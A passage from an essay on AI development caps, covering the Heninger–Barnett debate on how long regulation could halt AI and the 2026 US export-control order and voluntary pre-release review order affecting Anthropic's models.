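Heninger and Barnett disagree less than it first appears. According to Heninger, Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might stop AI for about 50 years and thinks that only a much longer halt, such as 1,000 years, would need something more drastic. Most of Heninger's evidence covers about 50 years. He replies that a police state would not last 1,000 years either, since any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. For someone drafting a five-year cap, their agreement that ordinary institutions could keep AI capped for half a century matters more, because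 that is long enough for most people now alive to miss the benefits.

### What the United States restricted in 2026

The US government briefly restricted two of the world's most capable AI models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

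The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Temporary limits on an OpenAI release the same year also affected access for only weeks.

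The order ended, but the government had shown that it could use export controls to take a released model away from its users almost immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. A company that could check might block only foreigners under a similar order. That order might last longer, because fewer customers would lose access and fewer people would object.

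The executive order of 2 June had a more lasting effect. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can look for national security risks. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any intention to create a compulsory licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that it also sets up lasting arrangements, including secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a review period managed by the government. The order gave several agencies 60 days to complete their first tasks (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026)).

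A future government could make the reviews compulsory without designing them from scratch. Something similar happened after 1974, when the halt to recombinant DNA research ended within months but the oversight that replaced it lasted half a century. A voluntary review is still much weaker than a cap, since a developer can refuse to take part or release its model after the 30 days.

None of these measures limited how capable a system could be. Anthropic could keep training stronger models throughout June, so no overhang built up and nobody had to decide whether a new level of ability was safe. The order also hurt a large company and its paying customers, who knew what they had lost and wanted it back, whereas patients under a long cap would not know what they had lost.
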